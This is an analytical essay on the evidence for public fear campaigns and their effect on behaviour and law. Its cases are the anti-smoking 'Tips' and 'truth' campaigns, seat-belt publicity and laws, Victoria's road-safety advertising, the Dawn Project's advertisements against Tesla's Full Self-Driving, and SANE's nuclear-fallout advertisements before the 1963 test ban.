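*Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation* (Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues, 2020) followed 9,653 smokers in a national online panel between 2012 and 2018. The researchers matched each survey response to the amount of "Tips" advertising that had aired in the person's television market over the previous three months, then adjusted for income, education, health and other factors. Their model predicted that 32.5% of smokers would try to quit in a three-month period without the campaign. The average amount of advertising, about twelve viewings per person, raised that figure by 3.9 percentage points.

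Across all adult smokers in the country, this comes to 16.4 million quit attempts over seven years. About 7.2% of those who tried were still not smoking six months later, and the researchers assumed, based on other studies, that 15.3% of them would relapse over the following year. That leaves about one million lasting quits (16.4 million × 0.072 × 0.847). In 2013, McAfee and colleagues had reached a similar estimate for the first year, with 1.6 million attempts and 100,000 sustained quits.

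The increase in quit attempts is better established than the estimated million quits. The researchers could measure sustained quitting in only four of the seven years, and took the relapse rate from studies of other smokers. Several of the researchers also worked for the CDC office that ran the campaign. In *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019) also found the link between the campaign and quit attempts in a separate federal survey, so a quirk of the online panel is unlikely to explain it.

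Calls to the quitline support the same conclusion. A study reported in Powers Health's *CDC cuts key smoking programs despite success in curbing smoking rates* (2025) attributed nearly 2.1 million extra calls between 2012 and 2023 to "Tips". The national campaign went off the air around September 2025. At an organisation that runs quitlines in 19 states, calls in the first half of 2026 were 25% lower than a year earlier. They fell by about 45% in Texas but 18% in New York, which kept some anti-smoking advertisements running. States were also losing federal money for tobacco control, so the missing advertisements may not explain all of the decline.

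It is too early to see any effect on smoking itself. ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) gives a rate of 9% for 2025, down from 42% in the mid-1960s, but "Tips" aired for much of 2025.

### Disease, deceit or harm to bystanders

Goldman and Glantz's *Evaluation of antismoking advertising campaigns* (1998) reviewed 186 focus groups in which more than 1,500 children and adults discussed 118 advertisements that had aired, along with ideas that were never produced. They concluded that messages about industry manipulation and the harm done by secondhand smoke worked best. Messages about addiction and quitting could help if campaigners combined them with one of those themes. Warnings about long-term illness, short-term effects or romantic rejection did not work.

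This is weak evidence against frightening people with disease. Focus groups record what participants think will persuade them, and the state campaigns' own advertising agencies ran these groups. The results of "Tips" also suggest that this approach can work. *Characterizing tobacco control mass media campaigns in England* (Langley, Lewis and colleagues, 2013) summarises international evidence that the most effective campaigns warn of the consequences of smoking and feature real smokers telling their stories.

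The disagreement may be partly about audiences. A 15-year-old has little reason to worry about cancer at 60 but may resent a company that is trying to fool him. A 50-year-old smoker with a cough may already be frightened and need a reason to act today. Campaigns also mix their messages. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* followed young people at high risk of smoking. Compared with those who remembered few "truth" advertisements, those who remembered many had 1.29 times the odds of believing that cigarette companies try to get young people to smoke. The differences were larger for beliefs about health. Those who remembered many advertisements had 1.84 times the odds of believing that smoking would kill one in three people who start by 18, and 2.57 times the odds of believing that people risk harming themselves by smoking a pack or more a day. The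 "truth" campaign, famous for attacking the industry, may therefore have worked largely by making smoking seem more dangerous.

Advertisements about secondhand smoke also give nonsmokers, who are most of the electorate, a reason of their own to want rules about where other people smoke. A smoker's account of throat cancer gives them much less reason to want such rules.

### The industry's "Think. Don't Smoke"

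In 1998 the cigarette maker Philip Morris launched its own national youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke". In its advertisements, according to Newswise's *Youth smoking prevention campaign increases accuracy of teens' peer smoking perceptions*, young role models gave their reasons for not smoking. The advertisements did not mention disease or the industry's conduct. The "truth" campaign instead gave teenagers facts about tobacco and its marketing, and avoided telling them what to do.

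Early research suggested that the campaign did harm. A 2002 evaluation by Farrelly and colleagues, cited by the National Cancer Institute, linked teenagers' exposure to the campaign with a stronger intention to smoke within the next year and more favourable attitudes towards tobacco companies. But this link might arise because teenagers who are already drawn to smoking pay more attention to a cigarette company's advertisements. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, which followed a group of young people over time, found that remembering the advertisements had virtually no effect on their attitudes. It is therefore doubtful that the campaign backfired, but there is little sign that it prevented smoking.

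Prevention may not have been the main aim of the tobacco companies' youth campaigns. *What types of tobacco control public service advertisements work for Chinese adolescents*, a 2025 study in which the Philip Morris advertisement ranked among the least effective, cites internal company documents. These show that the companies tracked media coverage and their corporate image but never checked whether fewer teenagers smoked. The industry could also use such campaigns to argue against public ones. When Minnesota was preparing its programme in 1984, the industry promoted a youth scheme called "Helping Youth Decide" and told taxpayers that the state would be duplicating existing work.

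### Support for laws

There is much less evidence that these campaigns built support for regulation than that they reduced smoking. The most direct finding comes from an independent evaluation in California in 1998. Young people who had seen more of the state's advertising were more in favour of restrictions on tobacco marketing and had a lower opinion of the industry. This fits the campaign's emphasis on corporate deceit, but young people who already distrusted the companies may have remembered the advertisements better. The finding also concerned teenagers, most of whom could not vote.

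Truth Initiative describes a larger study that surveyed nearly 9,000 people aged 15 to 21 every six months between 2014 and 2016. Greater awareness of "truth" was associated with stronger support for a social movement to end tobacco use. Someone could support such a movement without supporting a particular measure, such as a higher cigarette tax or age limit. The evaluations of "Tips" measured quitting and calls for help, so they don't show whether its advertisements made anyone favour smoke-free laws, taxes or age limits.

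It is also difficult to credit the advertising with the laws because voters in California, Massachusetts and Arizona approved a higher cigarette tax first, and the tax then paid for the campaign. The early results may have encouraged other states to copy the policy, and Arizona's campaigners, who won their vote in 1994, were encouraged by California and Massachusetts. But that influence would have come from the example those states set rather than from advertising that changed viewers' minds.

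The 1998 settlement barred the American Legacy Foundation, which ran the national campaign, from lobbying and from taking sides on candidates or ballot measures. The National Cancer Institute regards public policy as the most effective way to reduce smoking, so it considers this restriction a significant gain for the tobacco industry. A tobacco programme can also fund both advertising and policy work from the same budget without one causing the other. The CDC office behind "Tips" separately advised states on indoor smoking bans and higher taxes, so a state that passed such a law while the advertisements ran might have done so because of the advice.

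### Lawsuits, budget cuts and the "vilification" clause

The industry's response to "Industry Spokesman" is unusually well documented because litigation later forced the companies to release their files. Within eight days of the first broadcast, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, had asked lawyers about suing and learned that it had no realistic chance of winning. One of its executives advised against answering on television, since that would shift the controversy from the advertisements to the industry. In May 1990, California faced a $3.6 billion budget shortfall, and doctors, hospitals, dentists and ambulance operators all wanted a share of the campaign's money. A Philip Morris memo that month proposed that the industry encourage them without being seen to take part.

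Pete Wilson, who became governor in 1991, did much of what the industry wanted. His January 1992 budget suspended the campaign's funding on the grounds that nobody had proved it worked. The survey showing the 17% fall in smoking came out four days later. His administration also refused to sign the advertising contract. The American Lung Association sued, and in April a judge ruled that the governor could not spend the money on something else. Even so, the contract lapsed for six to nine months. In 1996 the state health department banned the terms "tobacco industry", "nicotine addiction", "profit" and "lies" from the advertisements, and the campaign produced only one advertisement that year.

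Other states defended their programmes less successfully. Minnesota's governor ended its campaign in 1993, citing a fiscal crisis while the state was building a reserve, and health groups did not contest the claim. Arizona's health department restricted its first advertisements mainly to children, pregnant women and their partners, and barred any mention of addiction. In Florida, the legislature and Governor Jeb Bush cut the "truth" programme from $70.5 million to $38.7 million in 1999, although teenage smoking had fallen. Massachusetts cut its $48 million programme by 93% within a few years.

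Industry lobbying and donations accompanied many of these cuts, but this does not prove that the industry caused the cuts. Some of the deficits were real, and preventive programmes are easy to cut in a recession. Much of the history comes from Glantz and his colleagues, who were strongly committed to aggressive campaigns. The memos are the best evidence of intent, and they show that the industry saw budget crises as an opportunity.

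The companies also tried to control the message by contract. Florida's 1997 settlement barred the state from using the money for advertising directed against tobacco companies or their brands. The "truth" campaign at first got around this by not specifying who "they" were and by targeting the industry's advertising agencies and scientists. The restriction lapsed in 1998 when Texas won a settlement without one, because Florida was entitled to equally good terms. The national settlement had a broader clause forbidding any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company.

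In January 2002 the cigarette maker Lorillard gave notice that it would sue the American Legacy Foundation under this clause. One of its grievances was an advertisement about urea. Lorillard did not dispute that it added the chemical to cigarettes but objected to the implication that it was adding something like dog urine. The company initially sought damages of $1 but later demanded the return of everything it had paid towards the foundation since 1999. If other companies had followed, the foundation could have gone bankrupt. A Delaware court ruled in August 2005 that "truth" had not broken the agreement, because criticising a company is not the same as vilifying it, and the state's supreme court agreed. The foundation had received its last major settlement payment in 2003. The settlement let the companies stop paying after five years if their combined market share fell below 99.05%.

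The end of "Tips" is harder to interpret. In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off the staff of the CDC's smoking office as part of wider cuts to the federal government. Tobacco companies had given millions of dollars to political organisations linked to the president, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports no definitive evidence that the donations led to the cancellation. Congress restored the office's funding that summer, but its staff were still on paid leave in July 2026. By contrast, the health department had reversed most of the 229 layoff notices sent to the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco staff by March 2026, according to Truth Initiative's *What federal health agency cuts mean for tobacco control*. Under pressure from Congress, the CDC has since offered states $40 million to show old "Tips" advertisements.

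### What tobacco campaigners had on their side

By 1990 the science on the harms of smoking was settled, which limited the arguments that opponents of anti-smoking campaigns could make. In Minnesota, the Tobacco Institute planned to move the debate from health to economics and government intervention, where it thought its arguments were more credible. Campaigners against a technology whose dangers experts still dispute cannot expect their opponents to avoid debating those dangers.

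Anti-smoking campaigners could also show real victims. The people in "Tips" had visible injuries, and few viewers doubted that smoking had caused them. A campaign about an accident that has not happened yet has to rely on actors, animation or expert predictions.

The "Tips" ads paired frightening stories with free help, so viewers could act at once and researchers could count the calls. CBS News' *The quit‑smoking ads that helped millions are ending* (2025) attributes much of the campaign's success to this pairing. The experiments on fear appeals also support combining threat with efficacy.

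The last advantage was funding that lasted for years. Langley and colleagues cite evidence that people need to see about four advertisements a month before smoking rates fall. *Antismoking Media Campaign and Smoking Cessation Outcomes, New York State, 2003-2009* found that smokers became more likely to try to quit after 2003, but that the improvement levelled off in 2008 and 2009, when the state cut back its advertising. A cigarette tax was a convenient source of funds because it raised money every year without a fresh appeal to donors. However, its revenue fell as the campaign succeeded. California's media budget dropped from $23.3 million to $19.6 million in 1999–2000, partly because people were buying fewer cigarettes.

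## Seat belts, drink-driving and driver-assistance software

Seat belt use is easier to study than smoking because observers at a junction can see which drivers are wearing belts, while most evaluations of anti-smoking campaigns depend on people saying truthfully whether they have quit. Seat belts also allow a comparison between persuasion and compulsion, since campaigners spent years asking drivers to buckle up before governments required it.

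### Belt messages on a split cable network

In the early 1970s Leon Robertson and colleagues tested belt advertising in a medium-sized American city where 13,000 subscribers shared a cable television network. Half the subscribers received prime-time messages promoting seat belts, as often as a major advertising campaign would run them, and the other half received none. The researchers then observed drivers on the road and found no significant difference in belt use between the two groups, according to *Safety Sells*, Albaum's (2005) history of airbag regulation.

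Studies of the donated anti-smoking warnings had no such comparison group. In this study, both groups lived in the same city, with the same roads, police and local news. But the researchers tested only one set of messages in one city, and they measured what drivers did, not which laws drivers favoured.

The experiment's sponsor, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, was also a leading supporter of airbags, which protect people who won't wear a belt, so a null result helped its case. But other researchers got similar results. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, evaluated a 1971 campaign that relied on donated radio and television time. After 22,000 observations of vehicles and 2,000 telephone interviews, Fleischer concluded that the announcements had little effect on belt use or on attitudes to belts. Waller, Li and colleagues (1983),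 in *Evaluation of the Effect of Perception of Risk Messages*, tested messages about the risks drivers run, which also did not raise observed belt use.

Some campaigns did a little better. In the late 1970s a car-industry group spent nearly $1 million on advertising in southeast Michigan, and belt use there rose by 4 to 5 percentage points, according to the National Academies' *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*. Belt use in Sweden reached 36% in 1974 after three years of publicity and incentives, the highest rate recorded for the European campaigns of that period.

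AEF's *Seat Belt Education (1985-Present)*, an advertising-industry account, cites figures from before 1985 showing that 80% of Americans thought seat belts worked but only 11% regularly wore them, so disbelief was not the main obstacle. Buckling up is a habit, and fear appeals tend to work less well on habits than on one-off decisions.

Researchers therefore looked for something stronger than persuasion. A warning buzzer and light, compulsory in new American cars from January 1972, made almost no difference. In cars with the system, 18% of drivers wore belts, compared with 16% in cars without it. Ignition interlocks, which stopped a car from starting until the occupants had fastened their belts, raised belt use above 60% in some 1974 models. Drivers disliked them so much that Congress repealed the requirement that year. Laws that fined people for not wearing a belt were effective and, in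 most places, politically durable.

### Compulsion in Victoria, Britain and New York

The Australian state of Victoria was the first place with many cars to require seat belt use, under a law that took effect on 22 December 1970, according to Science Serving Society's *Occupant protection*. Belt use in Australia was about 22% after extensive publicity in the late 1960s. After the law, use in Victoria rose to 75% in metropolitan areas and 64% in rural areas. In the first nine months, deaths among vehicle occupants were 24% lower than a year earlier in metropolitan areas and 13% lower in rural areas. Every other Australian state had a similar law by January 1972.

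A newspaper campaign over road deaths accompanied Victoria's law and may have made it easier to pass. But the campaign was journalism, not paid advertising, and the figures above measure only what happened after belts became compulsory.

In Britain, seat-belt publicity ran through much of the 1970s, most famously under the slogan "Clunk Click", but belts did not become compulsory until 1983. That gap makes it hard to credit the publicity with the law. Seven other European countries had made belts compulsory by 1977, so British legislators could also point to results abroad.

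New York passed the first American seat belt law in 1984, after a coalition of medical groups started the effort. Legislators were already used to a related requirement, because Tennessee had required child seats in 1977 and 46 other states had followed by July 1984.

### Carmakers campaign for a law

After New York passed its seat belt law, the main force behind American belt laws was Traffic Safety Now, an organisation that carmakers founded and funded to avoid a different regulation.

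Since 1969 federal regulators had been trying to make manufacturers fit airbags or self-fastening belts, which work without any action by the occupant. Carmakers resisted for most of that time, but the insurer Allstate bought cars with airbags for its own fleet and promoted airbags in national print and television advertising. The Reagan administration cancelled the requirement, but the Supreme Court ruled against the cancellation in 1983.

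In July 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, restored the requirement with an escape clause. Manufacturers had to fit automatic restraints in 10% of new cars from September 1986, and the share rose in steps to all new cars from September 1989. But the government would drop the rule if states containing two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. The laws had to meet minimum standards, including a fine of at least $25. Airbag supporters called this clause the "trapdoor".

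Carmakers now had a strong reason to want belt laws, which would regulate their customers instead of their cars. Traffic Safety Now campaigned for them state by state. Airbag supporters wanted belt laws too, but worked to keep them from overturning the federal rule. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, said it would lobby for laws that stated they were not meant to do so. New Jersey capped its fine at $20. California included a clause that would cancel its belt law if the federal government counted it towards the two-thirds.

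Between 1984 and 1987, 31 states passed seat belt laws, and national belt use rose from 14% to 42%. In the states that passed laws, use rose by more than 30 percentage points on average, though it often fell back within a year. The carmakers did not get the exemption they wanted. In September 1986 a federal appeals court noted that laws covering half the country's population apparently fell short of Dole's standards. Manufacturers later fitted airbags widely, and by the early 1990s had found that driver airbags helped sell cars.

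The National Academies call Traffic Safety Now the primary stimulus for legislation in nearly all the states that acted after 1984. It is probably the closest road safety comes to an example of a paid campaign changing the law. But the organisation lobbied legislators as well as campaigning in public, and it had the car industry's money and a federal deadline to help it. Its success therefore doesn't show how much advertising would achieve on its own.

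The laws also provoked opposition. In 1986 Jerry Williams, a Boston radio host, led a revolt against the belt law in Massachusetts. According to Mental Floss' *When a Radio Host Led an Uprising Against Massachusetts’s Seat Belt Law*, he thought it unconstitutional for the government to make him wear a belt, though he did not object to wearing one. Listeners could accept every claim about crashes in a safety advertisement and still agree with him.

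### Whether opinion came first

Around 1980, neither the American public nor state officials showed much support for making seat-belt use compulsory. By July 1984, when Dole announced her rule, surveys had found majorities in favour in Michigan, Delaware and Ohio. The carmakers founded Traffic Safety Now in response to the rule, so its campaign can't have created those majorities.

Earlier publicity may have contributed. From 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, recruited doctors, schools, employers and civic groups to promote belts. Belt use rose from about 11% to 14% over the next three years. The National Academies report a common but unmeasured impression that this work made the later laws much easier to pass. Dole's department pointed to a grass-roots movement against drunk driving as a sign that attitudes to road safety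 were changing. Albaum thinks Dole's rule itself probably did most to change opinion on belt laws. He had sat on the insurance institute's board and worked for an insurer that supported airbags, though this judgement doesn't especially favour either organisation.

AEF gives advertising more credit, attributing much of the rise in seat-belt use to a national campaign featuring crash-test dummies that launched in 1985. It argues that the public's enthusiasm then spread to legislators. But New York had already passed a belt law by then, and states were making belts compulsory throughout the period in which use rose. If advertisers judge a campaign by belt use after a law takes effect, they will also count many drivers who are wearing belts to avoid a fine.

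The American record therefore offers little evidence that advertising created demand for belt laws. There is less evidence on this point from Victoria and Britain, where evaluations measured belt use rather than support for making belts compulsory. Years of publicity could still have made a law seem reasonable to people who never wore a belt voluntarily.

### Victoria's graphic advertisements

Nearly twenty years after its seat-belt law, Victoria became known for some of the world's harshest road-safety advertising. Hicks writes in *Mission* that the state's Transport Accident Commission (TAC), a public insurer created in 1987, set out to "upset, outrage and appal" the public. Its advertisements began in December 1989, when 776 people a year were dying on the state's roads. A little over two decades later, the annual toll was 287.

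These were paid fear campaigns, but they mainly supported existing rules. The TAC also funded enforcement. Police stopped drivers for random breath tests at large "booze buses", and a new speed camera programme caught speeding drivers. Advertisements about drink-driving and speeding ran at the same time.

In the early 1990s researchers at Monash University estimated how much the advertising had contributed. They statistically modelled the monthly number of casualty crashes using levels of enforcement and advertising, along with economic conditions. Unemployment mattered because people out of work make fewer optional trips, some of them risky. The models linked more advertising with fewer crashes, and the team used them to estimate the point where extra spending would bring diminishing returns.

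In 1996 Monash consultants used these findings to advise neighbouring South Australia to double the exposure of its television advertisements supporting breath tests and speed cameras. The state's road-safety office asked for the data so that it could check the models. The resulting paper, *Re-Investigation of the Effectiveness of the Victorian TAC's Road Safety Campaigns* (White, Walker and colleagues, 2000), disputed the evidence that the advertising worked. Monash replied the same year in *Response by Monash University Accident Research Centre* (Cameron and Newstead, 2000), which also sets out the main opposing arguments.

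White and colleagues argued that serious crashes had started to fall before the campaigns began. They also showed that a steady trend, the seasons and an index of economic activity could account for the monthly pattern in Melbourne from 1983 to 1992 without advertising as a factor. To test whether the amount of advertising mattered beyond whether a campaign was on the air, they put both measures into the same model, and neither had a statistically significant effect.

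Cameron and Newstead accept that serious crashes appear to have peaked in 1988, a year before the first TAC advertisement, but they say Monash only credited the advertising with contributing to later reductions, not with starting the decline. Their best counter-argument is that an economic index chosen for its fit leaves less for advertising to explain. White and colleagues admitted choosing their index partly because it peaked at about the same time as the crashes, and they smoothed it with figures from up to six months ahead. Even with this index, advertising about speeding remained strongly associated with fewer crashes in one of their models (p = 0.006).

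The test of advertising volume is also weaker evidence against advertising than it looks. The amount of advertising was zero before the campaign and high afterwards, so it closely tracked a simple on/off measure. When a model includes two measures this similar, each can lose statistical significance even if advertising works. The test does cast doubt on precise estimates of how many crashes an extra dollar of advertising prevents, and South Australia needed such an estimate before it doubled its advertising.

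A more basic problem is that advertising and enforcement increased together. In its stronger evaluations, Monash compared Victoria with New South Wales and found substantial reductions in serious crashes, but attributed them to breath testing and speed cameras "supported by TAC advertising". Monthly crash totals can't show whether drivers slowed down because they pictured an injured child or a speeding ticket.

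### Advertising with and without the police

Phillips, Ulleberg and Vaa (2011), in *Meta-analysis of the effect of road safety campaigns on accidents*, combined 119 results from 67 studies in 12 countries. On average, accidents were 9% lower with a campaign (plausible range 6% to 12%).

The 9% figure probably reflects more than advertising. An earlier version of the analysis, published by the Belgian road-safety institute Vias, used a wider set of 437 results covering belt use and speeding as well as accidents. More than half of those results had no control group, which matters because governments often launch campaigns after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do. Nearly half the results came from campaigns that ran alongside extra police enforcement.

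The average is also weak evidence about the effect of fear, because only 22 of the 437 results came from campaigns that used shocking scenes. Campaigns that mentioned a risk warned drivers about getting caught more than twice as often as about getting hurt.

Several reviews suggest that advertising achieves little by itself. Vaa, Assum and colleagues (2004) found that campaigns using only television, radio and newspapers had no effect on accidents, while police enforcement helped to explain why other campaigns succeeded. Hoekstra and Wegman (2011) cite a meta-analysis in which adding enforcement or education to a media campaign reduced accidents by more than 10%. The evidence for enforcement is less consistent in the Vias version, where its additional effect was close to statistically significant, but not significant, after the researchers controlled for other features of the campaigns. These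 reviews draw on overlapping studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Studies of seat belts give more direct evidence. In 1987 a highly visible police operation in Elmira, New York, raised belt use from 49% to 77%. In British Columbia, researchers compared a town that received publicity and extra enforcement with a town that did not. *The effectiveness of increased police enforcement as a general deterrent* reports no general increase in belt use in the comparison town, even though television announcements about belts happened to reach it during the experiment.

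The wording of a law matters for the same reason. Many American states let police ticket an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. When several states ran repeated waves of publicised enforcement in the 1990s, belt use rose by 16 to 17 points where police could stop a driver for the belt alone, but by only 5 to 6 points where they couldn't. Since 2000, American belt campaigns such as "Click It or Ticket" have spent more on paid advertisements that warn of enforcement. These advertisements still threaten drivers, but with a fine they can easily imagine and avoid.

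Laboratory studies help explain why warnings about death and injury work less well. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey et al., 2013) combined 13 experiments, with 3,044 participants in total, that compared people who saw a threatening message about driving with people who did not. In the four experiments that measured fear, the messages greatly increased it (a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with driving was only 0.03 and not statistically significant. The experiments measured driving by stated intentions, speed in a simulator and speed choices in response to a video, so even this weak result may not apply to real roads.

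In five of the experiments, people whose self-esteem depended partly on their driving said they would take more risks after a reminder of death. Road-safety campaigns especially want to reach this group. A later study by Carey and Sarma, *Threat appeals in health communication* (2016), found that frightening messages had a good effect on young male drivers when the messages also strengthened the men's confidence that they could drive safely.

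### The Dawn Project's advertisements against Tesla

Seat-belt campaigners could point to thousands of deaths a year and a device that clearly reduced them. Dan O'Dowd, a California software entrepreneur, has tried to frighten the public about software whose dangers are harder to measure. He founded and funds the Dawn Project, which campaigns against what it calls unsafe software. Its main target is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which can steer and navigate a car while a human driver supervises.

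In 2022 O'Dowd ran for the US Senate on a promise to get Full Self-Driving banned. That August he launched a nationwide television campaign based on a test that he said showed Teslas would "indiscriminately mow down children". He urged NHTSA to ban the feature until Tesla proved otherwise. Tesla's lawyers sent a letter demanding that he take down the test video, and the threat of legal action brought him more publicity. According to Fortune (2022), he used the letter to mock Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who had called himself a free-speech absolutist.

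O'Dowd bought a 30-second advertisement during the Super Bowl, American football's championship game, in February 2023. It showed a Tesla hitting child-sized mannequins and a stroller, swerving towards oncoming traffic and passing a stopped school bus (Autoblog, 2023). The advertisement ran only in selected cities and states. It cost almost $600,000 (Fortune, 2023), while a national spot cost $6 million to $7 million. A regional purchase like this would suit a field experiment on opinion.

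The Dawn Project ran the tests itself and chose which failures to show. Even if every clip is genuine, viewers can't tell from selected failures how often the software fails or whether an ordinary driver would have made fewer mistakes. Seat-belt advertisers had crash statistics to answer that kind of question.

O'Dowd's business also gave critics an easy reply. He owns Green Hills Software, which supplies Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, according to InsideEVs' *Dan O'Dowd Pays For Super Bowl Ad Directed Against Tesla's FSD Beta*. Musk's supporters accused him of a conflict of interest. He answered that Mobileye was only one of many customers and that his sole motive was safety, CarExpert reports. When he posted the advertisement on Twitter, which Musk owned, the platform attached a note describing O'Dowd as the owner of a competing company, according to CarAdvice's *Tesla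 critic spends big on Super Bowl advertisement*. Supplying a competitor is not quite the same as competing, but either could make viewers doubt the sponsor.

Musk treated the advertisement as free promotion. He thanked the sponsor for spreading the word that Teslas were ahead in autonomy, according to IoT World Today's *Super Bowl Ad Targets Tesla Tech* (2023). A viewer who had never heard of the feature might have learned mainly that a Tesla could drive itself.

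Within days of the broadcast, Tesla agreed to recall cars with Full Self-Driving after federal regulators found that the software increased the risk of a collision. O'Dowd declared partial victory (Hetzner, 2023), although the recall fell short of the ban he had demanded. Regulators need more than a few days to examine a car's software and negotiate a recall, so their work must have started before the Super Bowl. O'Dowd's earlier advertisements may have added to the pressure, but the sequence of events is no evidence that they did.

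O'Dowd returned to the Super Bowl in 2024 with two advertisements, which cost him $552,000, according to CarAdvice's *‘Boycott Tesla’*. The campaign had used mannequins, but one of these advertisements also cited a real victim, a 17-year-old in North Carolina whom a Tesla had struck as he got off a school bus, according to School Transportation News' *Super Bowl Ad Slams Tesla’s Full-Self Driving Mode Used Around School Buses*. The advertisements now called for a public boycott of Tesla, according to KTVU's *California tech leader targets Elon Musk, calls for boycott of Tesla*. Viewers could do this without waiting for a regulator, but it put pressure on Tesla's sales rather than on the rules for driver-assistance software.

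## Nuclear weapons: fallout advertisements, the test ban and "The Day After"

Nuclear testing gave campaigners against nuclear weapons in the 1950s a more immediate danger to talk about than a war that had not happened. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were exploding hydrogen bombs in the open air, and the wind carried the radioactive debris, called fallout, far from the test sites. Boyer (1984) recounts in *From Activism to Apathy* that American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. A year later, radioactive rain fell on Chicago.

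### From mushroom clouds to milk

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, introduced itself on 15 November 1957 with a full-page advertisement in the New York Times. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who co-chaired the group, wrote the text, and The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Request End of Arms Race* (1957) counted 48 signers. The advertisement warned of "a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed", but its text was abstract. The version that Oregon's Medford Mail Tribune (1958) carried two months later is mostly about America's moral purpose, the United Nations and loyalty to the human community, and it mentions the contamination of air, water and food only briefly.

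The advertisement was stronger on what to do. Cousins argued that halting tests would immediately remove one specific danger, be fairly easy to monitor, and give governments a place to start on wider arms control. Readers could cut out one coupon to send to President Eisenhower and another to send to SANE with money to reprint the statement in other towns. By the summer of 1958 SANE had about 130 chapters and 25,000 members, according to the reference entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*.

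That spring SANE had run a second, more frightening full-page advertisement. It showed a huge mushroom cloud and called on the United States to postpone its coming tests in the Pacific. It cited scientists' warnings that past tests would cause thousands of babies to be "malformed", and mentioned contamination in "the milk children drink". Time's *The Atom* responded sarcastically, describing one signer, the chemist Linus Pauling, as a longtime supporter of Communist-line fronts and remarking that such protests rarely preceded Soviet tests.

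Milk was an effective choice because the path from bomb to child was easy to follow. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, settled on grass, passed through cows into milk, and built up in children's bones and teeth, as History News Network explains. In Kim Witte's terms, most people already thought nuclear weapons were a severe threat, and milk made them feel personally susceptible.

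The best-known SANE advertisement, from 1962, showed Benjamin Spock, the country's most trusted author on childcare, instead of a mushroom cloud. The agency Doyle Dane Bernbach photographed him frowning down at a little girl, above the words "Dr. Spock is worried". Spock wrote the text himself. In its opening, quoted by Time, he said that past tests worried him less than the prospect of endless future ones. Parents knew him for telling them not to worry, so his alarm was more persuasive than another warning from a disarmament committee.

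Fear of fallout also came from sources other than SANE. Newspapers and magazines had been reporting on fallout for years, and Women Strike for Peace was campaigning on the danger in milk from 1961, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Next Time, Listen to Mother*. Americans drank less milk that year, which worried the Department of Agriculture enough to hold a conference. *President Says Milk "Offers No Hazards" from Fallout or Cholesterol* describes President Kennedy telling the delegates in January 1962 that milk was safe, then toasting them with a glass of it. Worries about cholesterol may explain some of the drop. But if fallout did put parents off milk, the message had a weakness, because a mother could protect her own child by buying less milk without opposing nuclear testing.

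### Fear of fallout and support for a ban

By the late 1950s, polls found that most Americans considered fallout a "real danger". In October 1958 the three nuclear powers stopped testing while they negotiated. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, gives much of the credit to the public concern that SANE and similar groups abroad had helped to create. The government's own deliberations offer some support for this. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned Eisenhower that the "slight military gains" from more tests would be "outweighed by the political losses", according to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*. Late in 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the pause to continue.

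Graham (1989), in *The Politics of Failure*, disputes the idea that fear of fallout drove opinion. He compared 42 national and 18 state polls and found only one survey, taken during the testing moratorium, in which a majority said the United States should stop testing in the atmosphere. By 1961 most people wanted American tests to resume, even before the Soviet Union broke the moratorium that August. But support for an agreement binding both countries was steady at around 70%.

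Graham concludes that SANE and its allies chose the wrong message. He argues that they hid the public's support for a treaty by pressing for a halt that could leave the United States exposed, and he holds them indirectly responsible for Kennedy's return to atmospheric testing in 1962. This is harsher than the evidence warrants, because SANE's first advertisement had asked all countries to stop testing, with the United Nations monitoring them. The criticism fits the mushroom-cloud advertisement much better. Graham also accepts that concern about fallout helped start the debate over testing.

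A poll by Louis Harris, published a week before the final negotiations opened in Moscow, supports the narrower point (Harris, 1963, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*). Of the 73% in favour, 47% approved without conditions and 26% wanted safeguards such as inspection. Only 10% of the public gave less fallout as their reason. Finding a way to end the tests (16%) and reducing the risk of atomic war (11%) both came up more often. Looking back, 82% approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing after the Soviets did, and 4% objected on health grounds. Harris seems to have counted one reason per person, so fallout may have been a second reason for many others. Still, after five years of warnings about milk, fallout was not the main reason people gave.

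### The treaty campaign of 1963

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Cousins was about to visit Moscow on an errand for Pope John XXIII, and Kennedy asked him to tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he wanted a test ban. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours that December. When negotiations stalled over how many inspections each side would allow, Kennedy sent Cousins back, and in April 1963 Khrushchev agreed to treat the dispute as an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to give a major speech on peace and wrote a draft that the president's speechwriter used. Kennedy spoke at American University on 10 June, and negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

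Wittner's account of the talks with Khrushchev relies on Cousins's memoir, *The Improbable Triumvirate* (1972), and memoirs tend to favour their authors. But Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission at the time, also thought the April meeting "helped to make history". Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, wrote that the State Department would never have proposed the speech on its own.

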